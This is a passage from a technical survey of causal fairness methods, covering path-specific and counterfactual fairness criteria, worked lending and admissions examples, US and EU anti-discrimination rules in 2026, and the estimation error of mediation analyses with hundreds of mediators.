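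The formula also requires *cross-world independence*. Among people with the same confounders, the mediator values they would have in one group must be unrelated to the outcomes they would have in the other group at any fixed mediator value. In an invented example where this fails, half of all applicants are suited to one department and half to the other. Women apply to the department that suits them, and get in half the time wherever they apply. Men apply where their parents tell them to, which is unrelated to what suits them, and get in only if that department suits them.

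Each department then admits half its male applicants and half its female applicants, so the formula gives a direct effect of zero. But if each man applied to the department he would have chosen as a woman, all the men would get in, so the true direct effect is 50 percentage points. Even an experiment that assigned both sex and department at random would find a 50% admission rate for every combination. The example is contrived, but no data could rule out a milder version. Loftus and colleagues note that statisticians have traditionally avoided quantities that depend on how a person's outcomes in different worlds are related. The natural direct effect is such a quantity, even though it is an average.

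Some pathways can't be separated even when there are no hidden confounders. In the construction example, the number of children could influence hiring both directly and through the strength test. To isolate the pathway from sex to children to the test to hiring, the test would have to respond to the number of children a person would have in group 1, while the employer responded to the number the same person would have in group 0. This requires knowing how those two numbers are related, and nobody can observe both for the same person. The data can separate pathways that leave the attribute by different arrows, but not pathways that leave by the same arrow and divide later. Linear equations give an answer in these cases only by assuming that the attribute shifts every person's mediator by the same amount.

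### Limiting average effects

Nabi and Shpitser, like Plečko and Bareinboim, define fairness by average effects in a population. Nabi and Shpitser look for a "fair world", the probability distribution closest to the real one among those that keep the unfair effect within chosen limits. They fit the model by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, but they allow only parameters that keep the estimated effect within those limits.

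A new applicant still comes from the real, unfair world. Nabi and Shpitser therefore ignore the applicant's values for any variables whose distribution may differ in the fair world, and average the prediction over the values people have in that world. This discards information about the applicant. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) revisits the treatment of new cases and describes it as a key difficulty of the approach.

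In the COMPAS data, Nabi and Shpitser treated the direct effect of race on reoffending as unfair and the effect through prior convictions as fair. Without a constraint, their model implied that a white defendant's odds of reoffending would be 1.3 times as high if the defendant were Black and had the same prior convictions. They then required this ratio to lie between 0.95 and 1.05.

| Model | Accuracy |
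|---|---|
| No constraint | 67.8% |
| Direct effect limited | 66.4% |
| Race left out | 64.0% |

They also estimated a direct effect for the commercial COMPAS score, using a model that predicted the score without race. They obtained an odds ratio of 2.1 and concluded that the score was severely discriminatory. That figure is hard to reconcile with the formula for the direct effect, which gives no effect for any prediction that doesn't use race. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) also says that leaving the sensitive attribute out of any predictor removes its direct effect completely. The ratio of 2.1 is therefore weak evidence against the score.

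Removing the direct effect can also enlarge the indirect one. Nabi and Shpitser note that in a linear regression, requiring a direct effect of zero amounts to dropping A from the inputs. In the linear example, suppose that the groups are equally large and that e has a variance of 1. The best prediction of Y from W alone then has a slope of

(2 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 3.25) / 3.25 = 0.96,

where 3.25 is the variance of W and 0.75 is its covariance with A. The direct effect on the prediction is zero, but the indirect effect is 3 × 0.96 = 2.9, almost twice the 1.5 found in the data. As in the example of the red cars, the regression has used W as a stand-in for the missing attribute. An auditor who regards the pathway through W as fair should still check whether the model has made its effect larger than it is in reality.

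### Correcting one person's record

Chiappa and Gillam apply pathway fairness to individuals. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair pathways only. Their method follows the same three steps as an ordinary counterfactual, but changes the attribute only in the equations where its influence is unfair.

For someone with A = 1 and W = 5 in the linear example, abduction gives e = 5 − 3 = 2, and the ordinary prediction is 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5. The corrected prediction depends on which pathways are unfair.

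| Unfair pathways | Corrected W | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4.5 |
| Direct only | 5 | 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Through W only | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 |
| Both | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

The corrections remove the direct effect (2), the indirect effect (1.5) and the total effect (3.5), respectively. They keep what is particular to this person, which an average over W would not. Someone in the same group with W = 1 has e = −2 and would get a prediction two points lower in every row.

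When a mediator is corrected, the variables it affects must be corrected too. In Chiappa and Gillam's example, sex affects a mediator M unfairly, and M affects another mediator L. Even if the direct influence of sex on L is fair, the recorded value of L contains some of the unfair influence that came through M. The method therefore computes a corrected M, uses it to compute a corrected L, and predicts the outcome from both.

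The result depends on the equations being right. If the true equation for M has a nonlinear term that the model omits, the estimated background term includes it and differs between groups, so the correction doesn't remove all of the unfair influence. To reduce this risk, Chiappa and Gillam add latent variables, estimate them with neural networks, and penalise any dependence on the attribute.

They tested the method on admission records for 4,526 Berkeley applicants, which they had altered so that departments discriminated directly against women. The mediator, department, needed no correction in this test. Predictions from both sex and department were right 71.6% of the time, and predictions from the influence of department alone were right 67.9% of the time. Their method reached 67.1%, so it lost little legitimate information.

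On the harder Adult census data, Chiappa and Gillam treated the direct effect of sex on income and its effect through marital status as unfair. An unconstrained model was right about 82% of the time, and Nabi and Shpitser's approach was right 72% of the time. The new method's accuracy fell as training continued under the penalty, from 80.2% after 8,000 steps to 79.4% after 15,000 and 74.0% after 20,000, when it was no better than a trivial classifier. Part of the gain over 72% at 8,000 and 15,000 steps could come from unfair influence that remains in the latent variables. This can't be ruled out because nobody knows the true corrected values of marital status, education or occupation.

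### One definition with two choices

*PC-Fairness* (Wu et al.) gives a single definition that has these criteria as special cases. An analyst chooses a set of pathways, π, and a set of facts about the person, O. The unfair effect is the change in the probability of a given prediction, among people for whom O holds, when a change in the attribute is transmitted only along π.

| Criterion | Facts about the person, O | Pathways, π |
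|---|---|---|
| Average total effect | None | All |
| Natural direct effect | None | Direct only |
| Counterfactual fairness | Attribute and covariates | All |
| Chiappa and Gillam's criterion | Attribute and covariates | The unfair ones |

Most of the difficulty depends on which facts the analyst conditions on. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that under the standard fairness model, the data identify average direct and indirect effects for the whole population, for one group, and for people with given confounders. Once the facts include mediators or the outcome, the effects are generally not identified, even with a complete causal graph. *Fair Enough?* (2023) argues more generally that the more finely an analyst divides the population, the more likely the analysis is to need modelling assumptions beyond the data.

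### Whether pathways avoid the difficulties of counterfactual fairness

Kashyap and colleagues prefer pathway criteria to counterfactual fairness because pathways let them divide a disparity into parts and connect each part with a known problem in medicine, such as biased clinicians or unequal access to care. They mention the instability of high-dimensional counterfactuals as a limitation of causal fairness in general, not as a reason to choose pathways.

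Their reason is better than the argument from difficulty, which treats two changes as one. Estimating an average effect is easier than estimating effects for individuals, because the analyst no longer has to infer anyone's background, but restricting the effect to some pathways makes estimation harder. The average total effect needs no information about the mediators, so estimating it doesn't require overlap in hundreds of variables or cross-world independence. If ease of estimation were all that mattered, an analyst should choose the average total effect over a direct or indirect one.

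Averages can also hide unfairness to individuals, which is the weakness that led Kusner and colleagues to define fairness at the individual level. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of a start-up that hires young men 20 percentage points more often than young women, and older women 20 points more often than older men. Half of the applicants are young, so the two gaps cancel and the natural direct effect is zero. Among the women who apply, who are somewhat younger than the men, the direct effect is 3.6 points. Separate estimates by age show the 20-point gap in each direction.

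Separate estimates work here because the company recorded age. They can't reveal harms that cancel out across an unrecorded characteristic, and dividing people by many characteristics soon leaves too few in each category. In the invented university with two departments, the direct effect of −0.2 points also hides a 20-point difference in engineering, and there the dividing variable, department, is a mediator.

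Pathway fairness for individuals, by contrast, protects each person but needs abduction for every mediator that requires correction. The flip model of test scores has a counterpart in the linear example. If e follows a normal distribution centred on 0, and W equals e in group 0 and 3 − e in group 1, the records look the same as before, but the person with W = 5 has e = −2 instead of 2. If the pathway through W is unfair, the corrected prediction is then 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1 instead of 3.

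The direct pathway is an exception because an auditor can test a predictor for direct unfairness to one person without abduction. The auditor changes the attribute in the predictor's input and leaves the recorded mediators as they are, although the altered record may describe a combination that never occurs. The test requires more equations as the auditor examines more of the causes behind the record. If all pathways are unfair, Chiappa and Gillam's criterion is the same as counterfactual fairness and needs the same equations.

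The main argument for pathway criteria is therefore that they can permit legitimate influences. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in the later edition of *Causal Fairness Analysis*, suggest that society may be to blame for steering women away from certain departments even if the university itself does not discriminate. Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of sex on admission, so it can't express that distinction. A pathway criterion can express it if someone has decided which influences are legitimate.

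## Deciding which pathways are unfair

People who disagree about which pathways are unfair can reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Take a lender that scores loan applicants by

score = 500 + 5P + 10J,

where P is a rating of the applicant's postcode and J is the number of years in the current job. The lender doesn't use race. Suppose that belonging to group 1 lowers P by 4 points because of segregated housing, and lowers J by one year because employers dismiss members of the group more readily. Each point of P also adds a quarter of a year to J, since good postcodes are closer to steady work. Race then affects the score along three pathways:

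- through postcode alone: −4 × 5 = −20 points
- through job history alone: −1 × 10 = −10 points
- through postcode and then job history: −4 × 0.25 × 10 = −10 points

The lender approves scores of at least 640 and refuses an applicant from group 1 who scores 622. An auditor judges the refusal by adding back the points that the applicant lost along unfair pathways.

| Pathways the auditor counts as unfair | Corrected score | Verdict on the refusal |
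|---|---|---|
| All three | 662 | Unfair |
| Through job history alone | 632 | Fair |
| Both pathways that include job history | 642 | Unfair |
| None | 622 | Fair |

If the auditor first treats every pathway as unfair and then permits all those that run through postcode, the corrected score drops from 662 to 632 and the refusal counts as fair, even though the model, the applicant and the data have not changed.

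An auditor might instead let the lender use the postcode rating, but object to applicants losing points because a poor postcode kept them from steady work. Both pathways that include job history are then unfair, and so is the refusal. This conclusion needs an extra assumption, such as the linear equations used here, because the two pathways through postcode start with the same arrow from race, and their effects can't be separated from data alone.

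There are reasons to classify the pathway through neighborhood as either fair or unfair. A mortgage is secured by the house, so local prices affect how much the lender would recover after a default. But if segregation confined people to poor areas, a lender that counts location against them disadvantages them again. Both points can be true, so better data on repayment would not settle the classification. The choice can greatly affect an audit's result. In the New York mortgage records, an auditor who permitted every mediator would classify most of the racial gap in denials as fair.

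### How discrimination law treats the same influences

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, which means using a neutral practice that harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised employers' liability for disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. If a practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with *business necessity*. Even then, a worker can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

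Disparate treatment corresponds only roughly to the direct pathway, and business necessity only roughly to a permitted mediator. Disparate treatment depends on the decision-maker's reasons, so a lender that uses postcodes to keep out one racial group commits it even though race has no direct effect on the lender's scores.

A disparate-impact claim usually starts from a difference in outcomes between groups, which can include a spurious part, such as one due to a difference in age. The defendant then has to justify the practice, not the causes of the difference. A lender could defend its postcode rating by showing that the rating predicts default and that no alternative that does less harm would work as well. It would not have to explain why members of group 1 live where they do, although an auditor classifying pathways would mainly consider that question.

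Courts use counterfactual reasoning, though without structural equations. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court considered an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men. The majority compared him with a woman who is attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and concluded that his sex made the difference. Justice Alito objected in dissent that these two employees also differ in sexual orientation. Both sides were willing to imagine changing the employee's sex, but they disagreed about what should stay fixed, as auditors do when they classify mediators.

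### American rules in late 2026

Federal agencies largely stopped enforcing disparate impact liability after an April 2025 executive order called for eliminating it as far as possible. But agencies can't repeal statutes, so the legal position now depends on the kind of decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau no longer interprets the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering disparate impact, usually called the "effects test" in lending. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July, a neutral criterion such as postcode violates the rule only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people by group.

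The Bureau reasons that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court found in other statutes. It also worries that liability for effects could lead lenders to take race into account when designing their policies. Opponents point to the Act's history, including a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. On 29 October, two organisations sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them.

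Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. Federal rules could therefore permit a postcode rating for a car loan but leave the same rating open to challenge for a mortgage.

In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had been interpreting the law's disparate-impact provisions unconstitutionally. The Justice Department considers an employer's selection procedures "presumptively job-related" and holds that only those with "no plausible job-relatedness" can create liability. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that a group of equal-employment leaders objected that this contradicts both Title VII and Supreme Court precedent.

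If a criterion such as job history is harmful, the 1991 text requires the employer to prove that it is necessary. The Justice Department's standard would accept almost any criterion with a plausible link to the work, so most mediators would be permitted unless someone could show that they were irrelevant. The opinion is not binding, as Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* notes, and the statute still allows workers to sue.

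Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission announced in August that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims but continue to bring disparate-treatment claims under the credit law. The Justice Department's rule for organisations that receive federal money now covers only intentional discrimination, although National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability* explains that data on unequal outcomes can still help to prove intent. States can go further. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement in lending and housing.

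A lender's attempt to be counterfactually fair could conflict with these rules. FairLearning usually needs data on each applicant's group, while the CFPB's official commentary allows credit-scoring systems to use age under certain conditions, but no other protected characteristic. Cut-offs of $50,000 for one racial group and $40,000 for another would be counterfactually fair under the income equation, but they would treat applicants differently by race. For employment tests, the 1991 law explicitly forbids adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex.

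### European rules

European Union law makes a similar distinction. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably on a protected ground than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. *Indirect discrimination* means using a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination is lawful only under narrow exceptions. Its definition has a counterfactual form, because the words "would be treated" allow a comparison with a hypothetical person, but the law doesn't prescribe a causal model.

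In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, to prevent tampering, but below two metres elsewhere. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had chosen the practice for reasons related to ethnic origin. Otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to show that no less harmful measure would work and that the harm was not excessive. In either case, ethnicity affected people's treatment through the same causal pathway, their district, but the legal category depended on the company's reasons.

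The EU's AI Act (2024) classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against any they find. It doesn't specify a fairness criterion or which causal pathways count as bias. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for lending and hiring.

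Article 10 also lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An auditor who tests a trained model could plausibly rely on this exception. The exception is harder to apply to a predictor that needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it is in use, because providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

None of these laws or agency rules requires a counterfactual or path-specific test. When rules name a statistic, it usually compares groups. The EEOC's guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The National Law Review reported that the agency planned to rescind the interpretive parts of those guidelines. New York City's law on automated hiring tools also requires audits that compare selection rates. These ratios can't show whether a gap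 arose through postcode, job history or race itself.

### Whether anyone can switch race or sex

Pathway criteria assume that race and postcode are separate, so that an analyst can change a person's race while holding their postcode fixed. Some critics reject this assumption. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) build on the work of Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar who argues that the counterfactual causal model is the wrong way to detect discrimination. They also cite Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who suggest that diagrams of what *constitutes* a social category may be needed instead of causal models.

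Marriage shows the difference between causing and constituting. Having a spouse is what being married consists of, not an effect of it, so nobody could change one and hold the other fixed. If belonging to a racial group partly consists of facing segregated housing and a certain kind of treatment, a causal arrow from race to postcode connects race to a part of itself. Changing race while keeping the postcode then has no clear meaning.

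Kasirzadeh and Smart go through three accounts of race and argue that none of them suits counterfactual fairness:

- *Essentialists* treat race as a biological trait. An analyst could at least imagine switching such a trait, but the account is scientifically outdated.
- *Sceptics* deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to switch.
- *Constructivists* hold that societies created racial categories through history and power. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that race in this sense is not open to counterfactual variation apart from the struggle against injustice that gives the concept its purpose.

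The argument against the constructivist option is the weakest. Money is also a social creation, yet having more of it changes what a person can do. The relevant question is whether race can vary separately from the mediators in a particular graph, and the answer may differ between mediators. In some cities, for example, segregated housing is plausibly part of what race means, but years in a current job are harder to regard as part of anyone's race.

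Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as holding everything else about the person fixed. That is true of a direct effect, but Kusner and colleagues' criterion fixes only the background variables, so it doesn't require anyone to separate race from postcode. Its weakness is instead that the more of a person's life depends on race, the less remains in the background variables to make the counterfactual person the same person.

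The objections therefore affect some criteria more than others.

| Criterion | Requires a clear meaning for changing someone's group | Requires separating the group from its mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, equalized odds | No | No |
| Same output when only the race entry in a record changes | No | No |
| Counterfactual fairness, average total effect | Yes | No |
| Direct, indirect and path-specific effects | Yes | Yes |

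Even demographic parity requires somebody to decide who belongs to which group, so it doesn't avoid every question about what race is. An auditor can change the race entry in a record and see whether the decision changes, but a model that doesn't use race, such as a lender's model that scores postcode and job history, passes this test automatically.

### Changing perceptions, or one cause at a time

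Kusner and colleagues point out that experimenters can vary perceived race, for instance by changing the names on job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people don't agree on what race is, and so don't agree on what perceiving it involves. But even without such agreement, an experimenter can find out whether employers call back applicants with one set of names more often than those with another. The result applies to those names, which may suggest social class as well as race.

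Such an experiment clearly defines only the direct influence of race on the person making a decision. It can't show how race affected an applicant's postcode.

Kusner and colleagues' other reply, that a change of race is shorthand for several narrower interventions, works better for the income equation. Suppose that the $10,000 loss in the income equation consists of $6,000 from unequal pay and $4,000 from unequal schooling. The applicant who earns $45,000 would earn $51,000 with equal pay, $49,000 with equal schooling, and $55,000 with both. With a threshold of $50,000, correcting pay alone would get the applicant the loan, but correcting schooling alone would not.

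Each of these counterfactuals is clearer than "had the applicant belonged to another race", and a policy could bring some of them about. But the analyst has to choose which interventions to bundle, and the reply can't restore a causal pathway from race to something that is part of race itself. It replaces the question about race with questions about wages and schools, which may be an improvement because employers and governments can act on those.

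### Keeping the group and changing the background

One can also reason counterfactually without changing anyone's group. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) start from a different outcome, such as a job offer, and ask what could have led to it for the person as they are. They use *backtracking counterfactuals*, which keep every equation in the causal model unchanged and alter the background variables to values that would produce that outcome.

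The calculation goes as follows:

1. Decide which background variables a person could change, and how likely each alternative is given the actual values. In the simplest version, characteristics such as race stay fixed and the changeable variables can take any value found in the population.
2. Keep only the alternatives that fit both what actually happened and the imagined outcome.
3. Run the unchanged equations forward from these alternatives to see what the person's circumstances would be.

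In their example, an employer hires everyone in the majority group but hires members of the minority only if their qualifications are above a threshold. Suppose that the groups are equally large, qualifications follow N(0,1) in both, and the threshold is 0. Half the majority would get an offer with qualifications below 0, and nobody in the minority would. The people who get offers with qualifications below 0 are therefore a quarter of the population. Since three-quarters of the population gets an offer, they receive a third of all offers.

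Bynum and colleagues define a person's *opportunity* as the circumstances in which that person could obtain an outcome. One of their criteria requires each individual's opportunity to match the whole population's, and this employer violates it. They also define the *effort* an outcome would require as the distance between a person's actual and imagined circumstances. Someone in the minority with qualifications of −1 would have to gain at least one point to get an offer, while a majority member with the same qualifications already has an offer.

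This approach avoids the objection to switching race, and Bynum and colleagues note that it doesn't require the attribute to vary independently of everything else. It still needs a causal model and a decision about what people can change, so Kasirzadeh and Smart's other objection, that every causal model reflects someone's standpoint, still applies. It also compares what different people would need to succeed, which doesn't show whether a particular applicant would have succeeded as a member of another group.

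Bynum and colleagues ask whether the qualifications in their example measure only what is morally relevant to the job, or also unequal access to resources. The same question applies to the lender that requires an income of $50,000. Comparing applicants with equal incomes treats the effect of group membership on pay as permitted. Two applicants from different groups who both earn $45,000 each need another $5,000, so the rule demands equal effort from them. Comparing applicants with equal backgrounds treats that effect as unfair. Two applicants with a background of U = 5 earn $45,000 in group 1 and $55,000 in group 0, so only the applicant from group 1 needs to earn more.

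## Estimating pathway effects with hundreds of variables

An auditor who has decided which pathways are unfair still has to estimate the effects along them. The natural direct and indirect effects both depend on the average of the mixed outcome Y(1, W(0)), in which people belong to group 1 but have the mediators they would have had in group 0. If the auditor overestimates this average, the estimated direct effect will be too large and the indirect effect too small by the same amount.

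### Building the estimate

*Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (Farbmacher, Huber and colleagues, 2020) gives a doubly robust estimator of the mixed average that uses four models.

| Model | What it predicts | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| g | Probability of belonging to group 1 | Z |
| h | Probability of belonging to group 1 | W and Z |
| m | Outcome of a member of group 1 | W and Z |
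| t | Average of m among members of group 0 | Z |

The procedure uses cross-fitting:

1. Split the people into folds and set one fold aside.
2. Fit g and h on the remaining people. Then divide these people in two. Fit m on the members of group 1 in one half, apply it to the members of group 0 in the other half, and fit t to the resulting predictions.
3. Give each person in the set-aside fold the score

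   t(Z) + (1 − A) × (m(W, Z) − t(Z)) / (1 − g(Z)) + A × (Y − m(W, Z)) × (1 − h(W, Z)) / (h(W, Z) × (1 − g(Z))).

4. Repeat until every fold has been the one set aside, and average the scores.

The first term predicts the mixed outcome. The second corrects t using the actual mediators of group 0. The third corrects m using the actual outcomes of group 1, giving the most weight to members whose mediators are typical of group 0. Subtraction then gives the direct and indirect effects.

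The invented university with two departments illustrates the correction. Let A = 1 for men, and suppose equal numbers of men and women apply. If men applied to the two departments in the same proportions as women, the university would admit 0.1 × 62% + 0.9 × 24% = 27.8% of them. Now suppose m predicts a 30% admission rate for men in literature, where the true rate is 24%.

1. The first term is 0.1 × 62% + 0.9 × 30% = 33.2%, which is 5.4 points too high.
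2. The second term averages zero, because t is exactly the average of m among women.
3. Men are 40% of the applicants to literature, so h = 0.4 and each man there has a weight of 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 3. These men are 30% of all applicants, and their admission rate is 6 points below the prediction. The third term is therefore 0.3 × 3 × (−6) = −5.4 points.

The estimate is again 27.8%. If h were also wrong, and the weight came out as 2.4, the correction would be only −4.3 points. The estimated direct effect of being a man would then be 0.9 points instead of −0.2, and the auditor would report a nonexistent bias towards men.

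### Which models the long record affects

An earlier version of the estimator, from *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, 2012), requires the probability density of the mediators in each group. This density is easy to estimate for one yes-or-no mediator, but for 768 numbers an analyst would have to estimate how common every possible record is among men and among women.

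Farbmacher and colleagues avoid this with Bayes' rule. The estimator only needs the ratio of the two densities, and

f(W | A = 0, Z) / f(W | A = 1, Z) = [(1 − h) / h] × [g / (1 − g)].

The analyst can therefore train a classifier to predict a person's group from the record. In the example, an application to literature is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as common among women as among men, and h gives the same ratio, 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

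This removes the density but still requires overlap in all the mediators, because the weight divides by h. If the true value of h for someone is 0.01 and the classifier returns 0.02, that person's weight is about half what it should be.

The analyst also cannot rely on the models that use only Z. In *Quadruply robust methods for causal mediation analysis*, Qi and Zhang (2026) list the pairs of models that are sufficient for the estimate to approach the truth: g and m, m and t, or g and h. Every pair includes m or h, which both take the whole record as input. Qi and Zhang's own estimator allows a fourth combination, but that requires a correct density ratio, which also depends on the whole record.

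A long list of confounders can be easier to handle than a long list of mediators. Farbmacher and colleagues simulated data on 4,000 people with 200 potential confounders and one yes-or-no mediator. The true direct effect was 0.75, and their estimates were typically off by about 0.04, or 5%. The conditions were favourable, since only a few confounders mattered much and the outcome equation was simple.

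Other methods for long records also rely on assumptions for their accuracy. *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Mediation Models* (2026) lets the numbers of mediators and confounders grow with the sample, but assumes that every relationship is linear. One version of Qi and Zhang's estimator can give valid confidence intervals even if some models are wrong, provided that few variables matter. If the outcome model is wrong, the number of variables that the weights depend on has to be small compared with √n / log d, where d is the number of covariates. For 768 covariates, and ignoring constants, that benchmark is about 15 with 10,000 people and 48 with 100,000. The assumption that few variables matter can be plausible for a list of diagnoses. It's harder to defend for the 768 numbers in the heart attack study, because a neural network that condenses a medical history won't necessarily concentrate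 the relevant information in a few of them.

### Simulations with known effects

Kashyap and colleagues tested how large the errors become in data whose true effects they knew. They simulated the data from the standard fairness model, using a separate neural network to generate the relationship along each arrow. Because they controlled the networks, they could force A to 0 or 1 and produce the mixed outcomes that real data never contain. The simulated datasets had 750 to 1,750 mediators and 10,000 to 100,000 people.

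With 750 mediators, about as many as in the heart attack study, the doubly robust estimate of the direct effect was wrong by 79% on average with 10,000 people and by 32% with 100,000. For the indirect effect, the average errors were 124% and 53%.

Kashyap and colleagues then tried reducing the number of mediators before estimating the effects. The best method was usually *permutation feature importance*, which shuffles one mediator's values among people and measures how much worse a model then predicts the outcome. They kept the 20% of mediators whose shuffling worsened the predictions most. The table shows the average errors with 100,000 people.

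| Mediators | Direct effect, all kept | Direct effect, top 20% | Indirect effect, all kept | Indirect effect, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 32% | 11% | 53% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 4% | 33% | 18% |
| 1,250 | 10% | 32% | 30% | 93% |
| 1,500 | 9% | 10% | 31% | 14% |
| 1,750 | 26% | 7% | 51% | 12% |

Selection helped a great deal in most rows, but with 1,250 mediators it tripled the errors.

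Each row of the table comes from a different simulated system with its own networks, and the system with 750 mediators has 10 confounders while the others have 30. The error in the direct effect falls from 32% to 9% and then rises to 26%. One row may be harder than the next for reasons unrelated to the number of mediators, so the table doesn't show how error grows as mediators are added.

The spurious effect gives some idea of how much the errors vary for reasons other than the mediators. Its estimate doesn't use the mediators, yet with 1,500 mediators its average error rose from 4% to 17% when the sample grew from 75,000 to 100,000 people. The intervals around the other errors are wide too. For the direct effect with 750 mediators and 100,000 people, the 95% interval runs from 2% to 103% without selection and from 1% to 32% with it.

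A small absolute error can also be a large percentage error when the effect is small. An error of 0.005 is 2.5% of an effect of 0.2, but more than 60% of an effect of 0.008, the size of the indirect effect that Kashyap and colleagues estimated in their heart attack records. A mistake in the mixed average changes both effects by the same absolute amount, so it is a larger percentage of the smaller effect. This may be why the indirect effect had the larger percentage error in all 20 combinations of sample size and record length when the researchers kept every mediator.

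When each person's record contains many variables, the error in an estimated pathway effect can be as large as the effect itself, even with 10,000 people, a correct causal graph and a doubly robust estimator. An auditor might then be unable to tell whether the model treats women better or worse than men.

### Why selecting by outcome can help

Some mediators differ between the groups but don't help to predict the outcome Y once the analyst knows the group, the confounders and the other mediators. The analyst can drop such a mediator without changing the direct effect, and keeping it reduces the overlap between the groups.

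Suppose that 768 independent mediators each differ by 0.2 standard deviations between two equally large groups. The best classifier would guess a person's group correctly 99.7% of the time with all 768 mediators, and 89% of the time with the 154 that remain after an 80% cut. If group 1 has 50,000 members, the effective sample size with 154 mediators would be about 105. That is still poor, but with all 768 a few people would dominate the average. The cut also helps the outcome model, which then has fewer coefficients to estimate from the same records.

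Kashyap and colleagues also tried keeping the mediators that differ most between the groups. Permutation importance usually did better, which makes sense if overlap is the main problem, since those mediators reduce it most. An autoencoder did worse than selection by outcome in most of the simulated systems. It has to preserve whatever varies most in the record, even if that variation is irrelevant.

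### How selection can discard a pathway

The effect through a mediator depends on how strongly the attribute affects the mediator and how strongly the mediator affects the outcome, but a procedure that ranks mediators by how well they predict the outcome mainly reflects the second. Suppose that, in a linear model, belonging to group 1 raises W₁ by 0.1 and W₂ by 2, while each unit of W₁ adds 1 to the outcome and each unit of W₂ adds 0.05. The effect through each mediator is 0.1. But if both mediators vary equally within each group, W₁ explains 400 times as much of the within-group variation in the outcome as W₂ does, so the procedure would keep W₁ and probably drop W₂.

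Such losses can add up. Suppose group membership raises each of 500 otherwise unrelated mediators by 0.2, and each unit of a mediator adds 0.01 to the outcome. The indirect effect is then 500 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 1. If the direct effect is also 1, an analyst who keeps only 100 of the mediators will find an indirect effect of 0.2 and a direct effect of 1.8, because the effect through the other 400 is counted as direct. An auditor relying on this estimate would overstate how differently the decision-maker treats the groups, since 0.8 of the supposed direct effect came through the record.

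Shuffling variables one at a time can also underrate mediators that carry overlapping information. If a record lists both a diagnosis of diabetes and a prescription for insulin, shuffling either one reduces the model's accuracy only slightly, because the model can still use the other. Both may therefore rank low even though they matter together.

A discarded pathway would explain the odd results with 1,250 mediators. Here are the average errors as the sample grows.

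| People | Direct effect, all kept | Direct effect, top 20% | Indirect effect, all kept | Indirect effect, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 43% | 24% | 121% | 65% |
| 50,000 | 22% | 44% | 40% | 94% |
| 75,000 | 16% | 33% | 36% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 32% | 30% | 93% |

The errors fall steadily as the sample grows if all mediators are kept. With selection, the indirect effect is still wrong by 84% or more from 50,000 people onwards, and at 100,000 the interval is fairly narrow, at 78% to 112%. More data have made the estimate converge on a wrong value. Selection helps at 10,000 people only because the full estimate is so noisy at that size that even a biased estimate has a smaller error.

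This is awkward for anyone who works with real records, where the true effects are unknown. Kashyap and colleagues used permutation importance for the heart attack data because it had worked best with 750 simulated mediators. That's reasonable, but the hospital's records could instead resemble the simulation with 1,250 mediators, and researchers couldn't tell this directly from the records.

An analyst can at least repeat the estimate while keeping different shares of the mediators. In the example with 500 mediators, the estimated direct effect would be 1.8 with 20% of them, 1.6 with 40% and 1.4 with 60%. A steady decline like this suggests that selection is causing some of the indirect effect to be counted as direct. It doesn't prove this, because the estimates also become less reliable as the analyst keeps more mediators.

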